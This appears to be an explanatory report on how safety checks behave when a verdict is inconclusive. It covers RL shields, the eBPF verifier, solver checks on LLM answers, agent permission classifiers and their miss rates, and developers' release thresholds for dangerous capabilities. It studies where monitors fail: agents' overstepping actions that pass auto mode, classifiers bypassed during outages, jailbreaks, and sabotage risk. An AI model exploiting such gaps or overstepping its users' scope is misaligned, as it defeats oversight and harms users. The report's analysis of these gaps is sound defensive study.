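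Shielding does not always reduce performance. The same survey tested it on a simulated drone that had to hold its position. Shielded agents never broke the safety limits, while unshielded agents kept breaking them even after training. When the researchers also deducted reward for each intervention, the shielded agents outperformed the unshielded ones on average, and lower intervention rates often came with higher reward. But these were simple tasks with a known model of the physics, and the researchers warn that an overcautious shield could keep a car stopped at the roadside forever.

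The penalty for interventions is also hard to set. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on how often a shield intervened, while a penalty of 0.1 taught the agent to avoid interventions above all else and sharply reduced its performance. If the penalty is too large, an agent may stop doing anything useful to avoid being blocked.

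How much a shield reduces an agent's reward can depend on the data used to build it. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields built from recorded data. On one task, shielded agents with little data learned safe policies that earned almost no reward, but with more data they did as well as unshielded agents. Some shields deliberately allow a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in a game with lava on the floor, such shields let agents reach a high reward early with only a few violations, while an unshielded agent continued to commit violations throughout training.

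### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux lets administrators add small programs to its kernel, the core of the operating system, through a system called eBPF, for example to process network traffic. A mistake in the kernel can crash the whole machine, so a well-established verifier checks each program first and rejects any it cannot prove safe.

According to Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, the verifier must establish that a program uses only the memory available to it and treats each piece of data as the right type. It must also establish that the program releases any locks it takes, finishes running, stays within its small working memory and avoids errors such as dividing by zero. The verifier follows the possible paths through the program and tracks what each value could be.

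The number of paths can grow very quickly, so the verifier limits program complexity, including size. *SafeBPF* (2024) puts the size limit at 4,096 instructions for programs from ordinary users and one million for those from privileged users. The kernel refuses to load a program that exceeds a limit, just as it refuses one with a real fault. This is usually safe because the kernel keeps running as before, but if the program was meant to filter hostile traffic, that traffic goes unfiltered.

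Jia and colleagues searched the records of three popular eBPF projects and found 72 changes that programmers had made to get safe programs past the verifier. They added two cases from other research and sorted the workarounds:

- In 27 cases, programmers split a program up or simplified it to stay within the limits. One program that speeds up a data cache needed two parts and ended up with seven, and its authors also had to restrict the size of the data it could handle.
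- In 22, they coaxed the compiler, which translates source code into instructions, into producing a form the verifier could follow.
- In 15, they rearranged code so that the verifier could keep track of a value.
- In nine, they avoided bugs in the verifier itself, which can differ between versions of Linux.
- In one, they rewrote standard functions for copying and filling memory.

These counts show what programmers have to do after a safe program is wrongly rejected, but not how often that happens, because the researchers looked only for such cases.

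The error messages make repairs harder. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) explains that a message identifies the instruction where the proof stopped, although the program may have lost the necessary information much earlier. In one example, the verifier rejects a correct program that only adds one to a number with an error about invalid memory access, because of how the compiler translated the program.

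Better analysis can remove some false positives without accepting unproved programs. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) adds a quick test for paths that can never run. The standard verifier rejected five safe programs because of such paths, and the modified verifier accepted all five. On 5,563 other test configurations, including 1,514 programs that a verifier should reject, both versions gave the same verdicts.

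*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that logical errors in the verifier also let unsafe programs through, and that the verifier's size and frequent changes make it hard to keep correct. Making the verifier stricter about programs it can't analyse would not help with programs it analyses wrongly. Jia and colleagues add that eBPF now aims to catch the mistakes of trusted administrators, not to stop attackers.

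Their own system, Rex, drops the separate verifier. Programmers write in a safe subset of the language Rust, whose compiler rules out many errors, and Rex checks the rest while the program runs. A timer stops a program that runs too long. Stopping it halfway could leave the kernel waiting for a lock that nobody will release, so Rex also cleans up whatever the program was using. Rex avoids many false positives, but users must trust the Rust compiler and the clean-up code.

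### Solvers that check a language model's answers

Amazon sells a similar check, called Automated Reasoning checks, for what language models tell people. A company supplies a document such as its staff handbook, which the product turns into logical rules. Language models then translate each question and answer into logic. A solver, a program that works out whether logical statements can be true together, compares the result with the rules. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists seven possible verdicts. VALID means the rules prove the answer, and INVALID means they contradict it. The other five call for different responses.

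| Verdict | Meaning | What the deployer should do |
|---|---|---|
| SATISFIABLE | The answer could be true or false, depending on missing facts | Ask for the facts or rewrite the answer to include the conditions |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The user's statements, or the rules, contradict each other | Ask the user to resolve the contradiction; if there is none, repair the rules |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The models disagree about what the text means | Ask the user to clarify; if it keeps happening, define the terms better |
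| TOO_COMPLEX | The check exceeded its processing capacity | Split the text into smaller pieces or simplify the rules |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text matches nothing in the rules | Treat that part as unchecked; add the missing terms or use another check |

Until one of these remedies works, a deployer who fails closed would withhold the answer and refer the user to a person. An application that blocks only INVALID answers fails open on all five. AWS ranks an ambiguous translation as worse than INVALID when it combines several findings into one result. It is more lenient about SATISFIABLE and allows the deployer to show the answer with a warning that it may be incomplete.

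That leniency can mislead people. One of AWS's sample rules makes full-time employees eligible for parental leave after more than 12 months. Suppose a chatbot tells a full-time employee with six months' service that she is eligible. If this is the only rule, the verdict is SATISFIABLE, because the rule defines who qualifies but doesn't exclude anyone else. A warning that the answer "may be incomplete" would do little to prepare her for being refused leave. The deployer should add a rule that specifies who doesn't qualify, and withhold such answers until then.

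Even a VALID result covers only the parts of the text that the models translated. In AWS's example, a student wants to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note, and the answer may come back as VALID if the rules have no term for a fake note. Deployers can set how many of the translating models must agree. Requiring less agreement produces fewer ambiguous results but more wrong translations, and the solver can reason correctly from a wrong translation to a wrong verdict.

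### Actions proposed by a language model

When a language model takes actions, the same kind of check can come before each one. In *SanDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) have a language model propose driving manoeuvres, ranked from best to worst. Their system translates each manoeuvre into logic, adds the traffic rules, and computes which positions the car could reach while following the manoeuvre, obeying the rules and avoiding other vehicles. If no such position remains at some moment, the system rejects the manoeuvre and tries the next.

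The system carries out a fail-safe plan if no manoeuvre passes the safety check, if the model invents something, or if its answer is late because the connection has dropped. The car's safety therefore doesn't depend on the model being right or even available, though it still depends on accurate predictions of other traffic.

This works because driving has a small set of manoeuvres and rules that engineers can state mathematically. An agent that can run any command on a computer has no such set, so developers mostly rely on learned classifiers, which the next section discusses.

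### When failing closed is safe

A safe fallback has to exist before the system starts. The induction for cars begins with a parked car, which stays parked if it can't verify its first plan. If a task can't be stopped safely partway, any block has to come before the first step.

The fallback also has to stay available when the check fails. Pek and colleagues store the last verified fallback in a separate, redundant memory so that the car can carry it out even if its main computer breaks down. The extra memory wouldn't help if the sensors missed an obstacle, because the fallback relies on the same sensor data as the plan. A fallback can also run out. Circling, for example, is safe for a real aircraft only while it has enough fuel, a limit that a simulation may leave out.

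Finally, blocking one step must not leave a task half done. Suppose a software agent transfers money by debiting one account and then crediting another. If the check on the second step times out, blocking that step leaves the money in neither account. Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted this way, even when the check is good. At the 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode, a task with 100 checked actions has about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are independent.

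The developer can avoid this by checking the debit and credit together before either runs, or by checking in advance that the agent can reverse the debit. Irreversible steps, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file, should come last, after the rest of the task has passed its checks.

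## Monitors that abstain from a verdict

A learned monitor is a model trained to tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. Unlike a verifier, which returns "unknown" when it can't complete a proof, the monitor scores every action it receives, even one unlike anything in its training data. If a developer wants the monitor to abstain, somebody has to decide which scores are too weak to count as a verdict.

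### Two thresholds

Suppose the score estimates the probability that an action is dangerous. The monitor might allow actions that score below 2%, block those above 60%, and abstain in between. Chow's rule can set these thresholds, but only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that a fifth of the actions scoring 20% are dangerous.

Selective classification requires less of the scores. They only need to rank the monitor's verdicts, so that wrong ones tend to get lower confidence than right ones. The developer keeps the *k* most confident verdicts out of *N* and discards the rest:

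$$\text{coverage}=\frac{k}{N}, \qquad \text{risk}=\frac{\text{wrong verdicts among the } k}{k}.$$

A plot of risk against coverage shows how many verdicts the developer must give up to reach a given error rate. For example, suppose two monitors each judge ten actions, and each monitor's verdicts are ranked from most to least confident. Monitor A is wrong on its 6th, 9th and 10th verdicts, and monitor B only on its 4th.

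| Coverage | 30% | 50% | 80% | 100% | Average over all ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of A | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 30% | 9.6% |
| Risk of B | 0% | 20% | 12.5% | 10% | 11.0% |

Researchers often reduce the curve to that average, called the area under the risk–coverage curve, and by this measure A is better. But a developer who can accept a 10% error rate could use all ten of B's verdicts and only five of A's. For this reason, *CorrectGuard* (2026), which uses a second model to predict whether a security filter's decisions are correct, warns against relying on the area alone. A monitor can also lower its risk by giving fewer verdicts. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods at the same coverage.

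A measured curve describes only the cases in the test. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports that Geifman and El-Yaniv added a guarantee for neural networks in 2017 by choosing the cut-off so that the risk stays below a limit with high probability. The guarantee holds for new cases drawn in the same way as the old ones.

### How much abstention helps

*Safety-Flag* (2026) tested six language models as content moderators and measured each model's error rate when it answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about. Abstaining at random leaves the error rate unchanged on average, so it serves as the baseline.

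| Model | Error, random half | Error, most confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Abstention helped every model, but it reduced the weak models' error rates by the smallest proportion. Llama-3.1-8B was still wrong on a third of the cases it was surest about. The best model abstained on half the cases, and the figures imply it would have been right on about 77% of them. The benchmark combines several datasets, and the best model's error rate was still only 4.9% when it had to answer half of each one, so skipping the hardest datasets doesn't explain its result.

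Overall error rates can mislead when dangerous actions are rare. If 100 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a monitor that confidently allows all 10,000 has full coverage and a risk of only 1%, but it catches none of the dangerous ones. A developer who cares about false negatives needs to limit the share of dangerous actions that the monitor allows.

### Conformal methods

Conformal methods can provide such a limit. For example, the developer scores 99 actions known to be dangerous and has the monitor allow only actions that score below the fifth-lowest of those scores. If a new dangerous action comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of landing in the lowest five, where the monitor would wrongly allow it.

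The developer can do the same with 99 harmless actions and have the monitor block only actions that score above the fifth-highest of those. If the two groups' scores overlap, an action between the cut-offs could belong to either group, and the monitor abstains. The guarantee holds however bad the scores are, because a poor monitor abstains more often.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 the developer might have drawn, and about one set in twenty gives a true miss rate above 9%. A developer who wants confidence in one particular cut-off needs more data and the kind of bound used earlier for failure rates. Even if auto mode's classifier had caught all 52 of the real overstepping actions in Anthropic's test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would have been 5.6%.

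Researchers have applied these ideas to language models that judge other models' answers. *SCOPE* (2026) has the judge abstain when it is uncertain which of two answers is better, to keep the error rate among its verdicts below a chosen level. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first produces a shortlist that probably contains the best answer, then picks one if it can certify the choice, and otherwise abstains or passes the case on. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) tries a second mode of evaluation on uncertain cases before abstaining. This settled more cases than abstaining immediately, and the error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target in every configuration tested.

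All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the ones used to set the cut-offs. As with tests of failure rates, a change in the mix of cases can make the error rate much worse, possibly without a rise in abstentions to warn anyone.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A monitor's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input resembles its training data. Many classifiers turn an input's distance *d* from the boundary between the classes into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which gives 88% at a distance of 2 and 99.995% at 10. If no training case was further out than 3, the training data provides no evidence about an input at 10, yet that input gets the higher probability. A confidence threshold between the two probabilities would accept the verdict on the input at 10 and send the more familiar input at 2 to a reviewer.

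Auto mode's classifier can answer only yes or no, so it has to give a verdict even on doubtful actions. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything Claude chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it counted a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

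*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the test had 128 scenarios and produced 253 actions, which a stronger Claude model labelled and humans verified. Auto mode let through 115 (81%) of the 142 actions that overstepped.

The published rates show where the misses came from. In 51 of the 115 cases the classifier never saw the action, because auto mode lets Claude edit files inside the project without review. Among the actions it did see, the results were:

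| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Overstepped | 27 (30%) | 64 (70%) |
| Harmless | 22 (32%) | 47 (68%) |

The classifier was no more likely to block an action that overstepped than a harmless one. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, and Anthropic has since replaced the classifier's model and added many rules. But a monitor ought to abstain in cases like these, because the user could clarify what they meant in a few seconds. Failing closed doesn't help here, since the classifier did give a verdict.

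Missing information can also go unnoticed. If a user tells Claude not to push code to the shared repository, the classifier will block a push. But Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. The classifier may then allow the push, because nothing in the text it receives shows that an instruction is missing. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for boundaries that must hold.

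Anthropic's rules also treat information the classifier knows it lacks differently depending on the action. The classifier blocks the forced deletion of a folder it can't identify. But if it can't tell whether a repository is public, it doesn't block a push for that reason alone and judges the content by its other rules. The distinction is reasonable if most pushes are harmless even to a public repository, though a leak can be as hard to undo as a deletion.

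### When "inconclusive" means "not yet"

Some monitors check a run against a precise rule instead of scoring it. Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which describes how events may follow one another in a run that never ends. A monitor sees only the part that has happened so far, *u*, so a version called LTL₃ gives three verdicts on a rule φ:

$$[u \models \varphi]=\begin{cases}\text{true} & \text{if every continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi\\ \text{false} & \text{if no continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi\\ \text{?} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

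The "?" means that the run could still satisfy or break the rule. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) explains that a monitor may give a final verdict only if that verdict can never change. For some rules, the monitor rarely or never reaches a final verdict.

| Rule for an agent | Can the verdict become true? | Can it become false? |
|---|---|---|
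| Never send customer data outside the company | No | Yes, at the first leak |
| Make a backup at some point | Yes, at the first backup | No |
| Make a backup, and delete nothing before then | Yes, if the backup comes first | Yes, if a deletion comes first |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |

Blocking on "?" would stop every run under all four rules before the agent did anything. The verdict on the first rule stays at "?" for as long as the agent behaves perfectly. Blocking under the second would prevent the backup that would settle its verdict. The verdict on the last can never be settled, because an unanswered request might still get an answer and a new request might always arrive. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives a similar example, a drone that must reach its destination and leave it infinitely often. Adding a deadline,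 such as one minute for an answer, makes the last rule possible to violate and therefore to enforce.

The monitor can test each proposed action before it runs by adding it to the run so far and blocking it if the verdict would become "false". The check is quick because engineers can build the monitor in advance. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes how to build one by combining two small machines, one for the rule and one for its opposite. The verdict becomes "false" when the machine for the rule has no acceptable continuation left, and "true" when the machine for its opposite has none.

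A later refinement splits the "?" verdict in two. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes monitors that return "presumably true" while a rule like the first is unbroken, and "presumably false" while a requirement like the second is unmet. A developer could let the agent continue on either verdict, but refuse to mark the task as finished while the verdict on the backup is "presumably false".

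None of this works if the monitor can't observe the relevant events. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, covers monitors that observe only part of a system. For these monitors, "?" can also mean that the rule may already be broken. For example, a monitor that can't read a file's contents can't determine whether sending the file would leak customer data. This kind of "?" is a gap in the check and a reason to fail closed, whereas a "?" about the future usually isn't. A monitor should report the two kinds separately.

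### The review load

Abstaining is only useful if someone or something settles the case afterwards. Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day and the monitor abstains on 0.5% of them. Reviewing those 5,000 cases at three minutes each would take 250 hours, or about 42 people reviewing for six hours each. At 50% abstention, the level in the *Safety-Flag* comparison, review would take 25,000 hours.

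Suppose that 50 of the 5,000 actions are dangerous. A reviewer would see a dangerous one about every five hours. If reviewers refused 13.6% of the dangerous actions, the rate at which testers in Anthropic's study refused planted commands, they would stop about 7 and approve 43. Failing closed would stop all 50 but also hold up 4,950 harmless actions. Reviewers could finish in 14 hours by spending ten seconds on each case, which would tempt them to approve everything.

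The study also suggests that people add little as a second check. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The classifier allowed 116 in all, so testers caught about 5% of its misses. They caught about 15% of the commands it blocked, so the ones it missed were even harder for people to spot.

A check that prompts users too often can also end up failing open, because they switch it off. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff let its coding agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python". Such a rule exempts almost anything, because a Python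 program can do whatever the user can.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

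OpenAI reduces the reviewing load by limiting which actions are reviewed. Codex does routine work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, and a second agent called Auto-review examines only its requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After those denials, Codex found a safer way to proceed in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. At that rate, a million actions a day would lead to 300 stops. If each took a person three minutes, they would take 15 hours in total, compared with 3,600 hours if people reviewed every request to leave the sandbox.

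The saving depends on how good the reviewing agent is. Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped, but this can't be compared directly with auto mode's 83%, which was measured on real cases. Unlike auto mode's classifier, Auto-review can resolve doubt by looking up missing facts with read-only commands. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer rarely does this and can still make mistakes, especially in unusual or hostile situations.

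Wrong blocks can also go unnoticed when the rate of questions is low. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a denial, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 actions, all harmless, has a 10% chance of at least one denial. Gusto would have to check a sample of the denials to estimate how many were correct.

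### When the monitor is down

Auto mode's classifier cannot output "I don't know", so its missing verdicts come from breakdowns such as an overloaded server. Anthropic's *Error reference* gives no frequencies for these breakdowns, but for any monitor that must output yes or no, nearly every "unknown" will come from such failures rather than from hard cases.

They also arrive all at once. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that two Claude models had elevated error rates for about two hours and 24 minutes on 25 February 2026, a month before auto mode was announced. If a monitor that checks a million evenly spaced actions a day failed completely for that long, 100,000 actions would have no verdict. The 0.5% abstention rate takes 20 days to produce that many. People would need 5,000 hours to review them, so a team hired to handle ordinary abstentions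 couldn't replace the monitor during an outage.

When a monitor fails closed, the agent stops whenever the monitor is down. If the agent and the monitor are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently, both are available 99.0% of the time, and the agent's monthly downtime doubles from 3.6 hours to 7.2. If they run on the same servers and fail together, the monitor adds little downtime, because the agent would have been down anyway.

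A spare monitor would help. Two independent monitors, each available 99.5% of the time, would be down at the same time for about a minute a month, though two models from one provider are unlikely to be that independent. In auto mode, Claude Code can switch to another classifier model if the usual one isn't available at the start of a session, but it then keeps the same model until the session ends.

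Anthropic also limits the damage by exempting file reads, searches, and edits within the project from the classifier, so Claude can still do them during an outage. The same exemption let through 51 overstepping actions in the stress test, so it keeps the agent useful but makes it less safe. Claude Code originally ended an unattended run after repeated denials, but it now leaves out the blocked action and lets Claude continue. That saves the rest of the work, but whoever set up the job needs to check afterwards what is missing.

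Codex, like newer versions of Claude Code, distinguishes missing verdicts from denials. It tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action is unsafe. After a denial, however, the agent must not try to get the same result another way.

The filter for harmful text in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request goes through unfiltered if the filter is down or too slow. The response carries the usual success code, with an error message in a separate field to show that the filter didn't run. An application that checks only the success code will treat unfiltered text as if it had passed, so a developer who wants to fail closed has to check the separate field too and withhold the text if it contains an error.

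## Releasing a model whose danger tests are inconclusive

Before releasing a new language model, the largest AI developers test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. They compare the results with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies call for stronger safeguards. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer can usually still release it after adding those safeguards. So when a result is inconclusive, the milder form of the rule is often appropriate, and the developer releases the model with safeguards it may not need.

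### Ruling a threshold out

Anthropic's main threshold in 2025 concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross it if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use such weapons. Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean asking amateurs to build a weapon. Developers test related abilities instead, and most of these tests can support only one conclusion, either that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't.

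| Test | Model does badly | Model does well |
|---|---|---|
| Exam on knowledge that the threat requires | Probably below the threshold | Inconclusive |
| Demonstration of the threat itself | Inconclusive | Threshold crossed |

A model that fails an exam on laboratory methods is unlikely to be able to guide an amateur through making a virus, but passing doesn't show that it can, because the work also takes manual skill, equipment and many corrected mistakes. In a demonstration, such as breaking into a fully updated web browser on its own, success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is inconclusive because the model might have succeeded with better tools or on the tenth attempt.

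Exams are quick and cheap, while demonstrations take weeks or months and are sometimes too dangerous to run. Developers therefore have many tests that can rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, but few that can show it has. Once models pass the exams, most results are inconclusive.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into packages called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 was meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and sophisticated thieves who don't work for a government. In 2025, Anthropic explained that a model needed ASL-3 if it had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet shown that it was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Anthropic therefore had to show that the weaker safeguards were enough before relying on them.

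In May 2025 Anthropic released its most capable model, Claude Opus 4, under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether the model needed this level, but "could not rule out the need". Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including tests on acquiring viruses. It also behaved more worryingly than Sonnet 3.7 in sessions with experts, and some outside testers said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested.

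The system card for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's published account of its tests, reports a trial in which people drafted plans to acquire a biological weapon. They scored 25% on average with only the internet, 42% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% with Opus 4. Writing a good plan is much easier than producing a weapon, so the trial didn't show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it made the claim that the model was "sufficiently far below" it hard to defend. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. For Opus 4, it also had to rule out the need for ASL-4, the level above ASL-3, and it did so.

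The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read what users send and what Claude writes, and cut off answers that would help with a biological weapon. At first they didn't cover the other kinds of weapon. Slower programs searched past conversations for anything the classifiers had missed. Outsiders could earn rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past the protections. Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions.

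More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. One of them limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Because the weights are large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which gives the company a chance to notice.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to add "only moderate compute overhead" and to block some legitimate requests. A few months earlier, Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* had reported that a research version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In January 2026 the company reported that a newer design refused 0.05% and added roughly 1%.

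Safeguards are easy to justify when they take away so little of a model's benefit. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a model is past the threshold, and safeguards would reduce its benefit by 2% but prevent all the extra harm, they are worth adding as long as a dangerous model released without them would do harm equal to at least a fifth of its benefit. Blocking the release would be worthwhile only if that harm were more than ten times the benefit. Real safeguards prevent only part of the harm, but they would have to prevent very little of it to close a gap that large.

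### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic said in 2025 that it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. By February 2026, it had kept ASL-3 in place for nine months. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. Passing the tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either, and the company called this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

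It had looked for better evidence and supported a long trial in a real laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. If last year's model gave amateurs serious help, this year's can presumably do the same. But a stronger model might give serious help even if last year's gave none. Slow trials can therefore show that a threshold has been crossed, but they can rarely rule it out for the model a developer is about to release.

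Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for automating AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming more difficult and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". "Does not cross" is also a weaker finding than "sufficiently far below". Anthropic supplemented the finding with a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, much as the policy would have required for a model past the threshold. Writing a report takes little effort and suits a case where people mainly need to examine the reasoning, but it doesn't restrain the model if that reasoning is wrong.

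### How and why Anthropic changed its rule

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3 instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the demanding requirements are in the recommendations. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that its model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own.

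The change matters little for the threshold that led to ASL-3. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company still plans to maintain or improve those protections. The change matters more at the next threshold, which covers models that could stand in for the few specialists able to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. For these models, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses. Its recommendation for the industry is stricter and would probably mean security at about the second-highest of RAND's five security levels.

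Under the old rule, a model that Anthropic couldn't place well below that threshold would have needed the next level's safeguards, whatever those turned out to be. Under the new rule, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is closer to the comparison of downsides described earlier than to a fixed default.

One of the reasons Anthropic gave was that the weak evidence made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. This explains why the thresholds failed as a public warning, but it doesn't count against a precautionary rule for Anthropic itself. The company had written the rule for cases of doubt and had followed it.

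The argument depends on the other reasons, cost and competition. ASL-3 proved affordable, but later levels might not be, and Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that the highest level of security is "currently not possible". If tests can never show that a model is below the next threshold, and nobody can build the required safeguards, a rule of "upgrade unless shown safe" becomes a permanent halt. Anthropic argued that if it halted alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research on leading models.

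Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word, and *TIME* reported that it had dropped its flagship safety pledge. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, says that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Such a promise is valuable mainly because it holds even when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic also can't say that the difficulty surprised it. By its own account, it recognised when it wrote the first policy that it would probably be unable to meet some of the later requirements alone, and it hoped that governments would have stepped in by then.

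The better defence of Anthropic's change is that it withdrew the commitment openly, which at least lets outsiders see what was dropped. The company says it considered keeping the old promise on paper by defining ASL-4 so loosely that compliance would be easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Anthropic also always called the policy a living document, but that defence would excuse any change.

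Anthropic also kept some conditional promises about models that can automate AI research. If it has or is about to have such a model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

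These promises reverse the effect of missing evidence. Doubt about the model triggered safeguards under the old rule, but the new promise to delay doesn't apply when there is doubt about competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to resolve that doubt. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its judgment at the time.

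### Precaution at other developers

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds in each area of danger, High and Critical. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a computer, as High in biology. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was acting as a precaution. It switched on the safeguards for High and released the system that month, as Anthropic had done earlier with Opus 4 under its own policy.

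In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models were likely to pose a high cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind sets a warning level, called an alert threshold, below each of its capability thresholds. This gives the developer a definite point at which to act before it knows whether a model has reached the capability threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction that August, and Google released it with additional safeguards while continuing to evaluate it. An alert threshold helps only if it is far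 enough below the capability threshold that a single new generation of models won't cross both.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk assessment in July 2025 that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Models in the yellow zone require stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and work on models in the red zone should be suspended. On biological and chemical risks, the laboratory said it could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone, and that firmer claims would need deeper study. Many of the models came from other developers and were already in use, so the laboratory could not hold them back, and a precautionary classification protects people only if whoever controls the model acts on it.

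### Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI faced a harder version of the problem with Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert views and a few days of internal tests. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

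| Date | Finding | What OpenAI held back |
|---|---|---|
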